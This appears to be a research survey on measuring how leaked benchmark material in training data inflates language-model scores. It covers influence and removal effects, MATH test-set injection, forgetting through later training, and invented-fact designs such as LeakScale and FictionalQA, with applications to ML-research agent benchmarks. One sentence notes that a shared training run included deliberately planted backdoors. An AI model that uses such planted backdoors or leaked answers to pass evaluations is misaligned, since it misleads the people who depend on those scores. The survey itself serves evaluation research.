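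In the same table, B has an influence of −4 points on C. The models trained on the template page were worse on average at predicting the news, even though the two are unrelated, because only one of the three models with B happened to have A, compared with two of the three without B. Averaging over hundreds of subsets cancels out such coincidences.

Zhang and colleagues found that the strongest influences in RealNews were between near-copies. Training on a Reuters article raised accuracy on the same article at a slightly different web address by 38 points. A story about a book by Pope Benedict raised accuracy on another site's version by 12 points, and a report of a turkey recall raised accuracy on a differently worded report by 4. When the influence was below 2 points, they saw no noticeable relationship between the texts. They suspected that more capable models would show strong influence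 between documents that share ideas but no wording, though their own models were too small to test this. One would look for this kind of influence between a winner's notebook and an agent's new code.

Feldman and Zhang had earlier measured influence on actual benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Using 4,000 classifiers, each trained on 70% of the training images, they found 888 test images (8.9% of the test set) on which accuracy depended noticeably on particular training images. They then removed all those training images from the full dataset and retrained. Over 100 runs, average accuracy on the 888 fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 2.5 points.

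This is a removal effect of about 27 points on those images, but not all of it is contamination in the everyday sense. The strongest influences almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, while most of the others came from similar-looking pictures taken separately. A classifier that recognises an unusual bee because it has seen a different unusual bee has learned something about bees, but influence on a single test item doesn't distinguish this from recognising a near-duplicate.

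Measuring a document's influence on several tasks can help show whether models learned an answer or a method from it. The same set of models can attempt both the target task and another that needs the same skill but whose answer isn't in the document. Suppose training on a notebook raises the medal rate in its own contest by 40 points. If the rate in similar contests doesn't change, the models probably learned an answer from the notebook, but if it rises there too, they probably learned a method.

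### Why a subset average is not a removal effect

Counterfactual memorization and influence are averages over models trained without much of the collection, while the removal effect compares training on the full data with training on everything except the removal set. Zhang and colleagues trained even their IN models, those whose training data included the document in question, on only a quarter of the documents.

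The subset experiment can make a document look more important than it is. Suppose that three posts each contain enough information for a model to win a contest. Removing one from the full data changes nothing, because the other two remain. But in the subset experiment, some of the OUT models for any one post will lack all three, so that post gets a positive score.

Training on subsets can also underestimate a document's influence. A terse write-up of a winning contest solution may be useful only to a model that already programs well. Models trained on a quarter of the data might fail the contest whether or not they saw the write-up, so its measured influence would be zero, even though a model trained on all the data might win because of it.

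Larger subsets bring the average closer to the effect of removing an example from the full data, but they leave fewer models in the OUT group. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise. Their CIFAR-100 retraining suggests that the gap between the average and the full-data effect may not matter much for finding influential examples, since the images they identified using subsets also mattered when removed from the full data. They removed the images as a group, though, so the result doesn't confirm any single image's score.

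### The cost for an ML research benchmark

The number of models needed depends on the precision required, not on the number of documents. Zhang and colleagues found that 192 models ranked the documents in almost the same order as all 400. But they averaged accuracy over many tokens, while an attempt at a Kaggle contest either wins a medal or doesn't. With 100 IN models, 300 OUT models and a medal rate of about one half, a single attempt per model would give a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way on the difference in medal rates. That would be enough to detect a notebook that raises the medal rate by 55 points, but not one that raises it by 5.

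At MLE-bench's original limit of 24 hours per attempt, just running 400 models once on each of the 75 contests would take 720,000 machine-hours, or 82 years on a single machine. If the compute needed for training is proportional to the amount of data, training 400 models on a quarter of the data each would take as much compute as 100 full training runs. Developers are unlikely to do this with a frontier model. Fitting a statistical model that predicts the result for any subset takes even more runs. Zhang and colleagues mention an example that used 300,000 runs on a small image dataset.

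Feldman and Zhang tried training a network once on all of CIFAR-100 and then retraining only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network. They found 38 memorized images this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The other layers had already learned from every image, so leaving one out when retraining the last layer made little difference. If an evaluator took a language model already trained on the Kaggle notebooks and fine-tuned it with and without them, the comparison could underestimate their effect for the same reason.

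A more realistic plan is to measure the average removal effect across the benchmark instead of the effect of individual documents. An evaluator could flip a coin for each of the 75 contests to decide which of two models gets all the material about it, and keep the rest of the training data the same for both. Each contest would then have one IN model and one OUT model. One round of attempts would take 3,600 machine-hours, and a useful estimate would need several rounds. The average would give little information about any one contest.

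Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, used a similar design, fine-tuning two models on complementary halves of a dataset. In one test, the models had to work out an applicant's portal number by applying a hidden rule to details in a file. They learned the rule and memorized almost nothing when it was easy, but memorized individual applicants' numbers when it was too hard to learn. Comparing the two models can therefore distinguish learning a rule from storing its answers, at least for short answers and models of up to a billion parameters.

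In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used a single pair of runs to study more realistic training. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the result with the developer's own run, which used the same data apart from these insertions. For documents the model had not seen before, one exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. This average effect was easy to detect, but individual documents varied too much to tell reliably, in most cases, whether a particular one had been inserted.

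The held-out partners were essential because training on scientific papers also made similar papers that the researchers had not inserted more predictable. This general improvement was larger than the extra gain from inserting a particular paper, and without the partners, the researchers would have credited it to the individual documents. About 89% of the average effect remained after the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turned the model into an assistant. This makes it more plausible that text from early training still affects a finished agent, although none of these measurements tested success at a task.

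### A metric that needs no retraining

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a much cheaper test that uses only the finished model. They split a training text into an opening p and a continuation s, and call it memorized if it passes two conditions:

P(s | p) > m  and  P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to continue p with exactly s. The second requires s to be much more likely after p than after other openings. To estimate P(s), the researchers put thousands of random openings from the training data in front of s and average the resulting probabilities of s. A stock phrase such as a famous politician's name is fairly likely after many openings, so it fails the second condition.

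The method requires access to the model's probabilities, a representative sample of its training text, and a suitable threshold n. The researchers set n for each model using commonplace sentences such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". They tested the method on models straight from pretraining and warn that later training could bias the estimate of P(s), which seriously limits the method's use for agents.

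To check the metric, they picked 50 Wikipedia passages, retrained a 124-million-parameter model without each one, and compared the counterfactual scores with the ratio in the second condition. The correlation was 0.71, so the ratio accounted for about half of the variation in the scores. They recommend it for ranking texts, but not as a substitute for the counterfactual score. When they applied the test to the largest OPT and Llama models in their study, which have 13 billion parameters, it rejected 55% to 90% of the sequences that would have been classified as memorized under the first condition alone.

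Filtering out common phrases still leaves answers that a model can work out. Suppose the training data contain the line "37 × 48 = 1,776". A model that can multiply will give 1,776 a high probability after "37 × 48 =" and a very low one after a random opening. The line meets both conditions and counts as memorized, although the model would have got the answer right without it. A correct line of code can likewise be probable in its own program and improbable elsewhere, so on ML research tasks the metric could count code as memorized when the model could have written it anyway.

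## Adding the MATH test set to pretraining data

In the subset experiments, a training document was either present or absent. On the web, a popular benchmark can appear many times, and a model is more likely to remember text that is repeated often in its training data. To study the effect of repetition, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which consists of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. A model tested on MATH has to write out a solution, which is closer to an ML research task than a multiple-choice test is, where the model only has to choose one of the given answers.

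The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. Copies of the test set replaced web text, so models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. The difference in score between a contaminated model and the clean model of the same size is therefore a removal effect, where the removal set is every copy of the test set and more web text replaces it. In an experiment like this, no overlooked copies remain after the removal, as they could in a real web crawl.

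The researchers trained one model for each combination of size and number of copies, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs. This hardly matters for a jump from almost no correct answers to almost all, but it makes small differences hard to trust.

### The same number of copies is a different dose

One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. (This is the Chinchilla ratio, named after a model whose developers estimated that it makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute.) The share of the training data that the copies take up is therefore

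dose = copies × 1.4 million / (20 × number of parameters)

| Parameters | Training tokens | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 0.68 billion | 0.21% | 2.1% | 21% | Too many to fit |
| 62 million | 1.24 billion | 0.11% | 1.1% | 11% | Too many to fit |
| 93 million | 1.86 billion | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 153 million | 3.06 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.6% | 46% |
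| 344 million | 6.88 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 20% |

Ten copies of the test set make up about 2% of the smallest model's training data, the same share as 100 copies for the largest model. Only the largest model's training data has room for 3,162 copies, which make up 64% of it. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so reaching 2% there would take more than 200,000 copies.

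Larger models gained more from any given number of copies, even though those copies were a smaller share of their data. A frontier model may therefore need far fewer copies than these models did to gain as much, but the experiment can't show how many fewer.

### Scores and reworded problems

With up to 10 copies, the models scored about the same as clean ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling. (The researchers also found a fault in a widely used scoring program, which had been marking about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong. They fixed it with the program's developers.)

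They then changed the problems in two ways. One version reworded the problems but kept the numbers and answers, and the other changed only the numbers and answers. On both, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones. The reported scores are all 0.04% or lower, or at most two of 5,000 problems. The models had memorized particular texts rather than a method, although models this small could hardly have learned to solve competition problems anyway.

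Rewording can also test for contamination with few resources, but it misses some cases. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* tried it on models fine-tuned with known amounts of leaked test material.

This 2026 paper measures the gap between scores on the original and reworded questions, and corrects it using a clean model. The gap grew with the amount of leaked material and stayed near zero for models fine-tuned only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions. But when the leaked material was itself a reworded version of the test, the gap was slightly negative (−0.091), because the models had memorized the new wording. A blog post that retells a winning Kaggle solution could go undetected in the same way.

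### Is one copy worth more than unlimited compute?

The most surprising claim in the MATH experiment concerns a single copy. It rests on a second measure, the loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens of the reference solutions. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve that relates the loss to the compute C used in training:

loss = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

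The second term shrinks as compute grows, so E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The estimate of E for clean training data is 3.594. Almost all the models trained with even one copy of the test set had a loss below that. If the curve is right, adding one copy lowers the loss to a level that no amount of extra compute could reach on clean data.

This assumes that the curve continues forever, a strong assumption that the researchers state openly. They fitted three unknowns to five model sizes, and the largest model used only about 100 times as much compute as the smallest. A loss of 3.594 means giving each token a probability of about 1 in 36 on average (a geometric mean). It is hard to believe that no model, whatever its size and however much of this web text it was trained on, could predict mathematics better than that. A safer conclusion is that adding one copy of the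 test set lowered the loss more than using about 100 times as much compute did.

Models trained with one copy of the test set had lower loss but still scored near the baseline. Removing the copy would have had almost no effect on their success, even though it had clearly changed the models. A method that detects a document's influence on probabilities may therefore be of little use for determining whether the model would fail the task without that document.

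### Dilution by later training

Schaeffer and colleagues also trained models on up to 16 times as much data, adding only fresh web text. The extra text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, because it diluted the test set in their training data. It began to raise the loss at 32 copies of the test set for models with 34 million parameters, and at a single copy for models with 93 million.

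Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tracked this forgetting over time in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount of data and inserted multiple-choice questions during the second fifteenth of training. Shortly afterwards, the model did much better on those questions than on others. After five more Chinchilla amounts of new text, this accuracy advantage had disappeared, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained, so the forgetting depended on new text.

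A similar pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Inserting four copies of several benchmarks partway through its training raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the model's weights slightly at every step. Step i multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γᵢλ, where γᵢ is the learning rate at that step and λ is the decay setting. The direct contribution of an early update is eventually multiplied by thousands of these factors and nearly vanishes. Bordt and colleagues calculated that weight decay would erase the direct contribution of the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training and the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's. Forgetting was even faster in their small model. But an early update also affects every later one,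 so the calculation is only a rough guide to what a large model has forgotten.

The model memorized questions best when their repetitions were spread evenly through training, even better than when they came near the end. A Kaggle solution that people keep reposting could be spread through the data in this way.

### Fine-tuning can hide or reveal contamination

AI assistants and agents are trained further after pretraining. For this stage, Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. Fine-tuning lowered the test loss when pretraining had included fewer than 10 copies of the test set, made no difference at 10 copies, and raised the loss above 10. On problems with changed numbers, it lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The heavily contaminated models were apparently getting better at mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorized,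 so a falling test score after fine-tuning can be a sign that contamination is fading.

At low doses, the opposite can happen. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained existing models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens. In one version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test sets of GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (short Python problems). By the end of this training, the contaminated and clean models scored about the same. Both then went through the same clean post-training, either fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. A gap reappeared, usually of more than 2 points and at most about 4.

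These gaps are small, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs. Still, the gaps are a reason to doubt that a model has forgotten a benchmark just because the benchmark's effect has vanished by the end of pretraining, where Bordt and colleagues stopped measuring. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did somewhat better on related tests that had not leaked, so part of their advantage extended beyond the leaked questions.

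The amount of fine-tuning also matters. In experiments on code, *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) found that large-scale fine-tuning removed the effect of leaked question-and-answer pairs in GPT-2, an early small language model. The effect was visible with no fine-tuning, or with fewer than five passes over 500 examples. Measuring the removal effect for an agent therefore requires comparing two complete systems, each with all of its post-training.

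### Temperature and solution length

The results so far used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most probable next token. At a temperature of 1, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test set. For models trained on 1,000 copies, it cut scores by a factor of 40, to the level of clean models.

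Accuracy fell most on problems with long solutions. With 316 copies, the same change in temperature lowered the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of about 400. We would expect this if the model had to recite every token correctly. At 99% reliability per token, it would recite 100 tokens without error 37% of the time, but 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts.

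In practice, reliability changes along the way, because each correct token makes it clearer which solution the model is reciting. The researchers described the loss at the t-th token as

loss at token t = E + A × t^(−α)

They distinguish three cases:

- If E is above zero, some risk of error remains at every token, and the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length.
- If E is about zero and α is 1 or less, the risk shrinks as the model goes on, but too slowly. Long enough solutions still fail.
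- If E is about zero and α is greater than 1, the risk shrinks so fast that even a very long solution has a reasonable chance of coming out whole.

Raising the temperature is roughly like dividing α by the temperature, so a model that can recite solutions of any length at a low temperature may make mistakes partway through at a higher one. But the evidence on long solutions is limited. Only 100 of the 5,000 solutions reach 800 tokens, and in the largest, most contaminated models, the loss rose towards the end of these long solutions, although the formula predicts that it should fall.

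Schaeffer and colleagues suggest raising the sampling temperature to expose contamination. This worked well on their models partly because those models couldn't do the mathematics, so they had no other way to reach the answer once they strayed from the memorized text. A capable model can use different words, or even make a mistake, and still finish the solution.

### Many doses in one training run

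Training a separate model for every dose is expensive, which is why the MATH experiment stopped at 344 million parameters. Bordt and colleagues instead planted different questions at different rates within one run. They pooled seven multiple-choice benchmarks, kept 10,000 questions out of the training data, and inserted other groups 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. The effect of contamination is then the difference in accuracy between a planted group and the held-out one:

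| Parameters | Held out | 4 times | 12 times | 36 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Each of these models trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Four repetitions of a multiple-choice test raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points, whereas 10 copies of MATH barely changed the score. This is probably because a faint memory can help a model choose between a few given answers but isn't enough to write out a whole solution.

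*Train Once, Answer All* took the idea further by running ten unrelated experiments in one training run, on subjects ranging from contamination to deliberately planted backdoors. Together they changed 1.8% of the data. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 15 days on eight graphics processors, using 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount. The contamination experiment held out 10,000 questions and planted others in the data: 8,000 four times each, 5,000 twelve times, 2,000 thirty-six times and a further 2,000 questions 144 times. Accuracy rose by about 1 point in the group planted four times and by 19 in the group planted 144 times. These gains were much smaller than those in the table above, as dilution would predict. In a separate set of questions inserted only early in training, the effect of 144 repetitions was still detectable at the end, so forgetting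 was not always complete.

### What a shared run loses

A shared run compares different questions, rather than the same questions with and without exposure as separate runs do. One group may therefore be easier than another, which is also a problem for the estimated performance gain. Random assignment makes this unlikely when each group has thousands of questions. But dividing MLE-bench's 75 contests among five doses would leave only 15 per group, so a few easy contests could decide the outcome.

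Planted material can also help with questions in another group. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all seven benchmarks and had to discard many questions. *Train Once, Answer All* tested for spillover by briefly training a partly trained model on one benchmark and measuring its accuracy on the others. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, which contains school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. There was no evidence of spillover by the same method between the ten experiments, which concerned very different behaviours.

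Spillover from the planted questions to the held-out ones makes the measured effect too small. Suppose a clean model scores 50%. After training on the planted questions, a model scores 65% on those and 53% on the held-out ones, because it has learned something about this kind of question. Comparing the two scores from this shared run gives an effect of 12 points, but the removal effect on the planted questions is 15. Finding the missing 3 points requires training a clean model as well. Bordt and colleagues did this as a check and found almost no difference on held-out questions (42.2% for a heavily contaminated model and 41.9% for a clean one).

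In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was clean, and the other was trained with extra texts inserted up to 256 times. These included book passages, biographies and test sets, so the researchers also trained three models with only one category each to check whether the categories affected one another. Their main comparison supports the importance of dose, because when a text was inserted the same number of times, models memorized it less well in the larger dataset.

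For Kaggle contests, spillover would be hard to avoid and worth measuring. Notebooks from different contests use many of the same methods, so planting solutions to some contests could well improve an agent's results in the others. A shared run would not show that improvement without a clean model for comparison.

### Long tasks with feedback

The MATH results make it unlikely that an agent wins a Kaggle medal by reciting a long notebook from beginning to end. The 344-million-parameter model reached the ceiling when each problem appeared about once per 69 million training tokens. Twenty copies of a notebook in 15 trillion tokens would be one copy per 750 billion tokens, which is about 11,000 times rarer. A frontier model needs fewer repetitions, and adapted versions of a popular notebook may act as extra copies, but a model sampling thousands of tokens of code at a temperature above zero still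 has many chances to make an error.

However, an agent may need to remember only one idea from the notebook, such as pseudo-labelling, so the notebook's length does little to prevent this kind of contamination.

Feedback also changes the effect of temperature. On MATH, the model had one attempt and a wrong token usually ruined it, so raising the temperature made the model less successful. An agent can run its code, correct its errors and keep whichever version gets the best validation score. If it has a 5% chance of recalling the winner's idea each time it drafts an approach, and the drafts are independent, it has an 87% chance of recalling it at least once in 40 drafts. Raising the temperature could therefore make a contaminated agent more successful, because random sampling gives it different ideas to test.

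Researchers also can't learn how memory combines with skill from models that score near zero without the test set. To study that, they would have to add contest write-ups to the training data of a model that already wins some medals without them, then compare its full-length attempts with those of a model trained without the write-ups.

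## LeakScale: adding facts that cannot be worked out

The researchers who added MATH to pretraining data trained every model from scratch, so they had clean models for comparison. That is too expensive for larger models, so most injection experiments start from a finished model, which may already have trained on any public test the researchers want to add. In *LeakScale*, Singh avoided this problem by inventing facts. Each task depends on an arbitrary value that appears only in the experiment's fine-tuning data, so a model that hasn't trained on the value can only guess it.

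### One task from training to score

Singh built 2,048 task families, half in Python and half in SQL, a language for querying databases. Each family has a short program with one value missing, four candidates for that value, and a key that identifies the family.

One example is a Python program that lists the ID numbers of all records at or above some threshold. The threshold could be 3, 5, 7 or 9, and a private registry links the family's key to one of these values, say 7. Nothing in the task makes 7 a better threshold than 5.

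Singh first checked that the choice mattered by running the program with each candidate on 16 hidden datasets and comparing its output with the output for 7. With a threshold of 5, for example, the program also lists records with values of 5 or 6, so its output is wrong for every dataset that contains such a record. A family entered the benchmark only if the registered value passed every hidden test and each of the other three failed at least a quarter of them.

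Singh then divided the families into two equal groups, A and B, and trained a separate adapter on each. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. If our family is in group A, the training data for adapter A contain two records about it. One gives the full task, including the key and the candidates, and the other gives only the key and the candidates. Both end with the answer, 7. Each record appears 32 times, so adapter A trains on the answer 64 times. Adapter B trains on the families in group B in the same way, but never on this key or its answer.

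In the test, the model receives the task, the key and the candidates, with an instruction to guess if it doesn't recall the value. It never writes any code. It picks one of the four values, and the grading program looks up how that version did on the hidden tests. The model answers 16 times with each adapter. If it picks 7 six times with adapter A and four times with adapter B, the effect for this family is 37.5% − 25% = 12.5 percentage points. The overall figure is an average:

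exposure effect = average over families of (accuracy with the adapter trained on the family − accuracy with the other adapter)

The SQL families differ in that their candidates are meaningless codes that stand for the values, so the model isn't given the numbers it is choosing between.

### The measured effects

Singh used two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma 4 31B. Each family came in three versions: the exact task from the training data, a paraphrase, and a restructured version with different names for the data fields. Both models answered every version 16 times with each adapter and 16 times with neither, for 589,824 answers in total. The effects below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

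| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Effect on exact task | Effect on paraphrase | Effect on restructured task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 (2.78 to 3.66) | +3.21 (2.80 to 3.62) | +3.28 (2.85 to 3.72) |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 (9.85 to 11.47) | +10.31 (9.47 to 11.16) | +5.60 (5.08 to 6.11) |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 (5.71 to 8.68) | +7.50 (6.06 to 8.94) | +2.80 (1.80 to 3.80) |
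| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 (2.97 to 5.56) | +4.09 (2.88 to 5.30) | +4.51 (3.26 to 5.76) |

(The two accuracy columns are for the exact task.)

Without exposure, the models scored almost exactly 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The effects of exposure are clearly above zero but small for a fact that the adapter trained on 64 times. If a model either recalls the value or guesses at random, its recall rate is the effect divided by 0.75, which gives about 4% for Mistral on SQL and 14% for Gemma.

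The sizes of the effects also depend on how Singh set up the test. During testing, Singh multiplied the adapters' contribution by between 0.28 and 0.44, depending on the model and language, and a larger multiplier might have produced larger effects. The temperature was 1.8 for Gemma on SQL and 0.7 in the other three cases. The results are therefore good evidence that exposure raised accuracy, but not that Gemma is more vulnerable than Mistral on SQL or less vulnerable on Python.

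### Why the effect survived rewording

The advantage was just as large on paraphrased tasks, whereas the gains from leaked MATH problems vanished when the problems were reworded. A model could succeed on the paraphrased tasks without having learned a method, by recalling the value from the key alone. All three versions of a family contain the same key, and half of the training records consist of little more than the key, the candidates and the answer.

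The data-file names left in MLE-bench's disguised Kaggle example could work as a key in the same way. If rewording leaves the cue in place, a gain that remains after rewording can still be pure recall.

Restructuring the tasks reduced the effect in two of the four cases, by about half for Gemma on SQL and by more for Mistral on Python. In those two cases, recall depended partly on the surrounding text.

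### What the paired design rules out

Each family is its own control, so differences in difficulty can't produce the effect, although they can produce an estimated performance gain. Singh also balanced the position of the correct answer and its rank among the candidates, so a tendency to choose the first option or the smallest number would not favour either adapter.

Comparing the two adapters also removes the effect of fine-tuning itself. For example, if fine-tuning taught a model to reply in the required format, and this alone raised its accuracy from 20% to 25% on every task, a comparison with the original model would count those 5 points as an effect of the leak. Both adapters would gain the same 5 points, so the difference between them would be unaffected. This effect was small in practice, since accuracy on unexposed families was always within a point of the original model's.

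The design can't isolate the effect of a single leak, because each adapter learned 512 associations together. The associations may have interfered with one another, in which case leaking one family alone would have had a larger effect than the average in the table.

### How far the result carries over

The exposure came during fine-tuning, shortly before the test. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that the gain from a leak was largest at the time of exposure and faded with further training. They also found that the initial gain was much larger for Python problems than for school mathematics. A model tested right after fine-tuning may therefore show a larger effect than one trained on the same material early in pretraining.

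In pretraining, though, much less exposure can make a difference. Wei and colleagues found that a single copy of a test item raised accuracy on three benchmarks of factual knowledge and common sense in models trained on 100 billion tokens. But the gain depended on the format, and when they inserted items as multiple-choice questions and tested them as fill-in-the-blank questions, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. LeakScale doesn't test the effect of changing formats, because its three versions all ask for the answer in the same form.

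Singh trained only one adapter for each combination of model, language and group, so the intervals in the table don't include variation between training runs. The results from eight adapters are all in the same direction, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But they are much weaker evidence of whether the effect for Gemma on SQL is typically 10 points or 5.

LeakScale's biggest limitation for ML research is that no amount of skill could supply the missing fact. This gives it a clean baseline, because an unexposed model is known in advance to score 25%. On Kaggle, an agent that never trained on the winner's post might still think of pseudo-labelling, or find something better after a day of experiments. The effect of removing the post therefore depends on how often skill can replace memory, which LeakScale holds at zero by design.

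### Invented events in FictionalQA

*FictionalQA* also uses invented material, but its documents look like ordinary web pages. The researchers had GPT-4o make up 100 events and write 15 documents about each, in the style of news reports, social media, encyclopedia entries, company manuals and blogs. GPT-4o then wrote 7,500 questions about them. The researchers asked GPT-4o each question without the documents and dropped those it could still answer correctly. They also removed duplicates, which left 3,036 questions.

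They then fine-tuned several models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The training data contained no questions, so a model had to pick up the facts from prose, much as it would from a Kaggle winner's blog post. In one experiment, they left out every document about a third of the events. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, improved almost equally on both sets of multiple-choice questions:

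| Questions about | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.91% | 45.31% | 13.40 points |
| Events left out | 30.51% | 43.44% | 12.93 points |

A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute 13.4 points to the documents. Only about half a point of that is specific to the events the model trained on, and with this many questions the margin of error is more than 3 points either way.

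The model can't have learned facts about events that were missing from its training data, so it must have become better at this kind of question. Some of the wrong options were easy to eliminate, which also helps to explain why the model started above 25%. One question asked who had discovered a phenomenon, and only one of the four options was a person's name. An odd option, "Western and Eastern", appeared in nearly a third of the questions, and the model often chose it before training. Switching away from that option accounted for 26% of the newly correct answers about training events and 30% of those about events left out.

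The held-out events gave *FictionalQA* a control that a before-and-after comparison lacks. They showed that most of the gain would have occurred without the relevant documents, so inventing the facts isn't enough to isolate their effect. Such gains were less likely in LeakScale because its correct answers were arbitrary and had no style to learn.

The format of the training text also mattered. The researchers trained a model on the structured lists of names, places and events from which GPT-4o had written the documents. The model nearly memorized these lists, yet its accuracy on the questions improved least. The comparison is uneven because the set of lists was much smaller and so was repeated more often in training. Still, the result suggests that several differently written accounts of a winning solution could help an agent more than many copies of a single summary.

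For ML research, an evaluator could combine the two approaches by inventing contests. Each contest would need a new dataset with a hidden pattern that a good agent could find by experiment, and a write-up that describes the pattern. One model would train on the write-ups for half of the contests, and a second model would train on the rest. Unlike in LeakScale, the model that had not seen a contest's write-up would sometimes succeed through skill.

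### When the starting model may not be clean

Good invented material takes work to write, and some research questions are about a particular public benchmark. Shihab and colleagues used SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. Their starting model, Pythia-160M, had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and they couldn't rule out that the Pile contained SQuAD. They therefore claimed to measure only the incremental effect of exposure, which is what further copies add to whatever the model had already learned.

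They inserted four copies of each of 200 questions and held out another 200. From their matched pairs of contaminated and clean runs, they calculated

incremental effect = gap between inserted and held-out questions after the contaminated run − the same gap after the clean run

The gap is measured in loss, scaled by how much the clean model's losses vary, and a positive number means that the inserted questions became more predictable. Over five pairs of runs, the average was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with their words shuffled. When the researchers inserted only the answers, the inserted items were more predictable by 0.19, but the clean run had about the same gap, so the difference between the runs was −0.01. Without the clean run, they could have mistaken an existing difference between the two sets of questions for an effect of exposure.

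The order of the first three results is less certain than it looks, because only 138 of the 200 questions had an acceptable paraphrase, so the paraphrased version had a smaller dose. The experiment also measured predictability, so it does not show whether the model answered more questions correctly.

An incremental effect can be much smaller than the removal effect. Suppose a model that had never trained on a benchmark would score 30%, the starting model scores 50% because of an earlier leak, and further copies raise its score to 60%. The incremental effect is 10 points, but removing every copy from all of training would lower the score by 30 points.

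A developer who controls pretraining can plant test items in the training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes using these items to correct a contaminated model's benchmark score when the developer has no clean model to compare it with. To test this, the researchers used the contaminated models from *Hubble* and treated their clean twins' scores as the correct ones. They set aside half of the test items, about 4,000, for calibration and drew simulated benchmarks of 500 items from the rest, with 30% of each contaminated. The correction relies on planted items having about the same effect as accidental leaks. For a Kaggle contest, the developer would need to plant something as useful as a winner's notebook, not just a copy of the task description.

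## Removing text, retraining, and finding that other copies suffice

Researchers who plant benchmark material in training data know how many copies they added, but nobody has such a count for text that was already on the web. Deleting one copy of a document may change nothing if the model can learn the same thing from another. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by deleting text from ordinary training data, retraining the model from scratch and checking whether it could still produce the deleted text.

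Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 33.6 billion tokens from educational web pages. The researchers gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and let it continue at temperature 0. In 151,598 cases it produced exactly the next 25 tokens. They deleted these 50-token sequences from the data, trained a new model on the rest and gave it the same openings.

They repeated this with four filters. The narrowest deleted only exact copies of the sequences. The other three deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens, respectively, with one of the sequences.

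| What the filter deleted | Training tokens left | Deleted sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing a run of 20 tokens | 99.38% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing a run of 10 tokens | 98.38% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing a run of 5 tokens | 69.05% | 1.1% |

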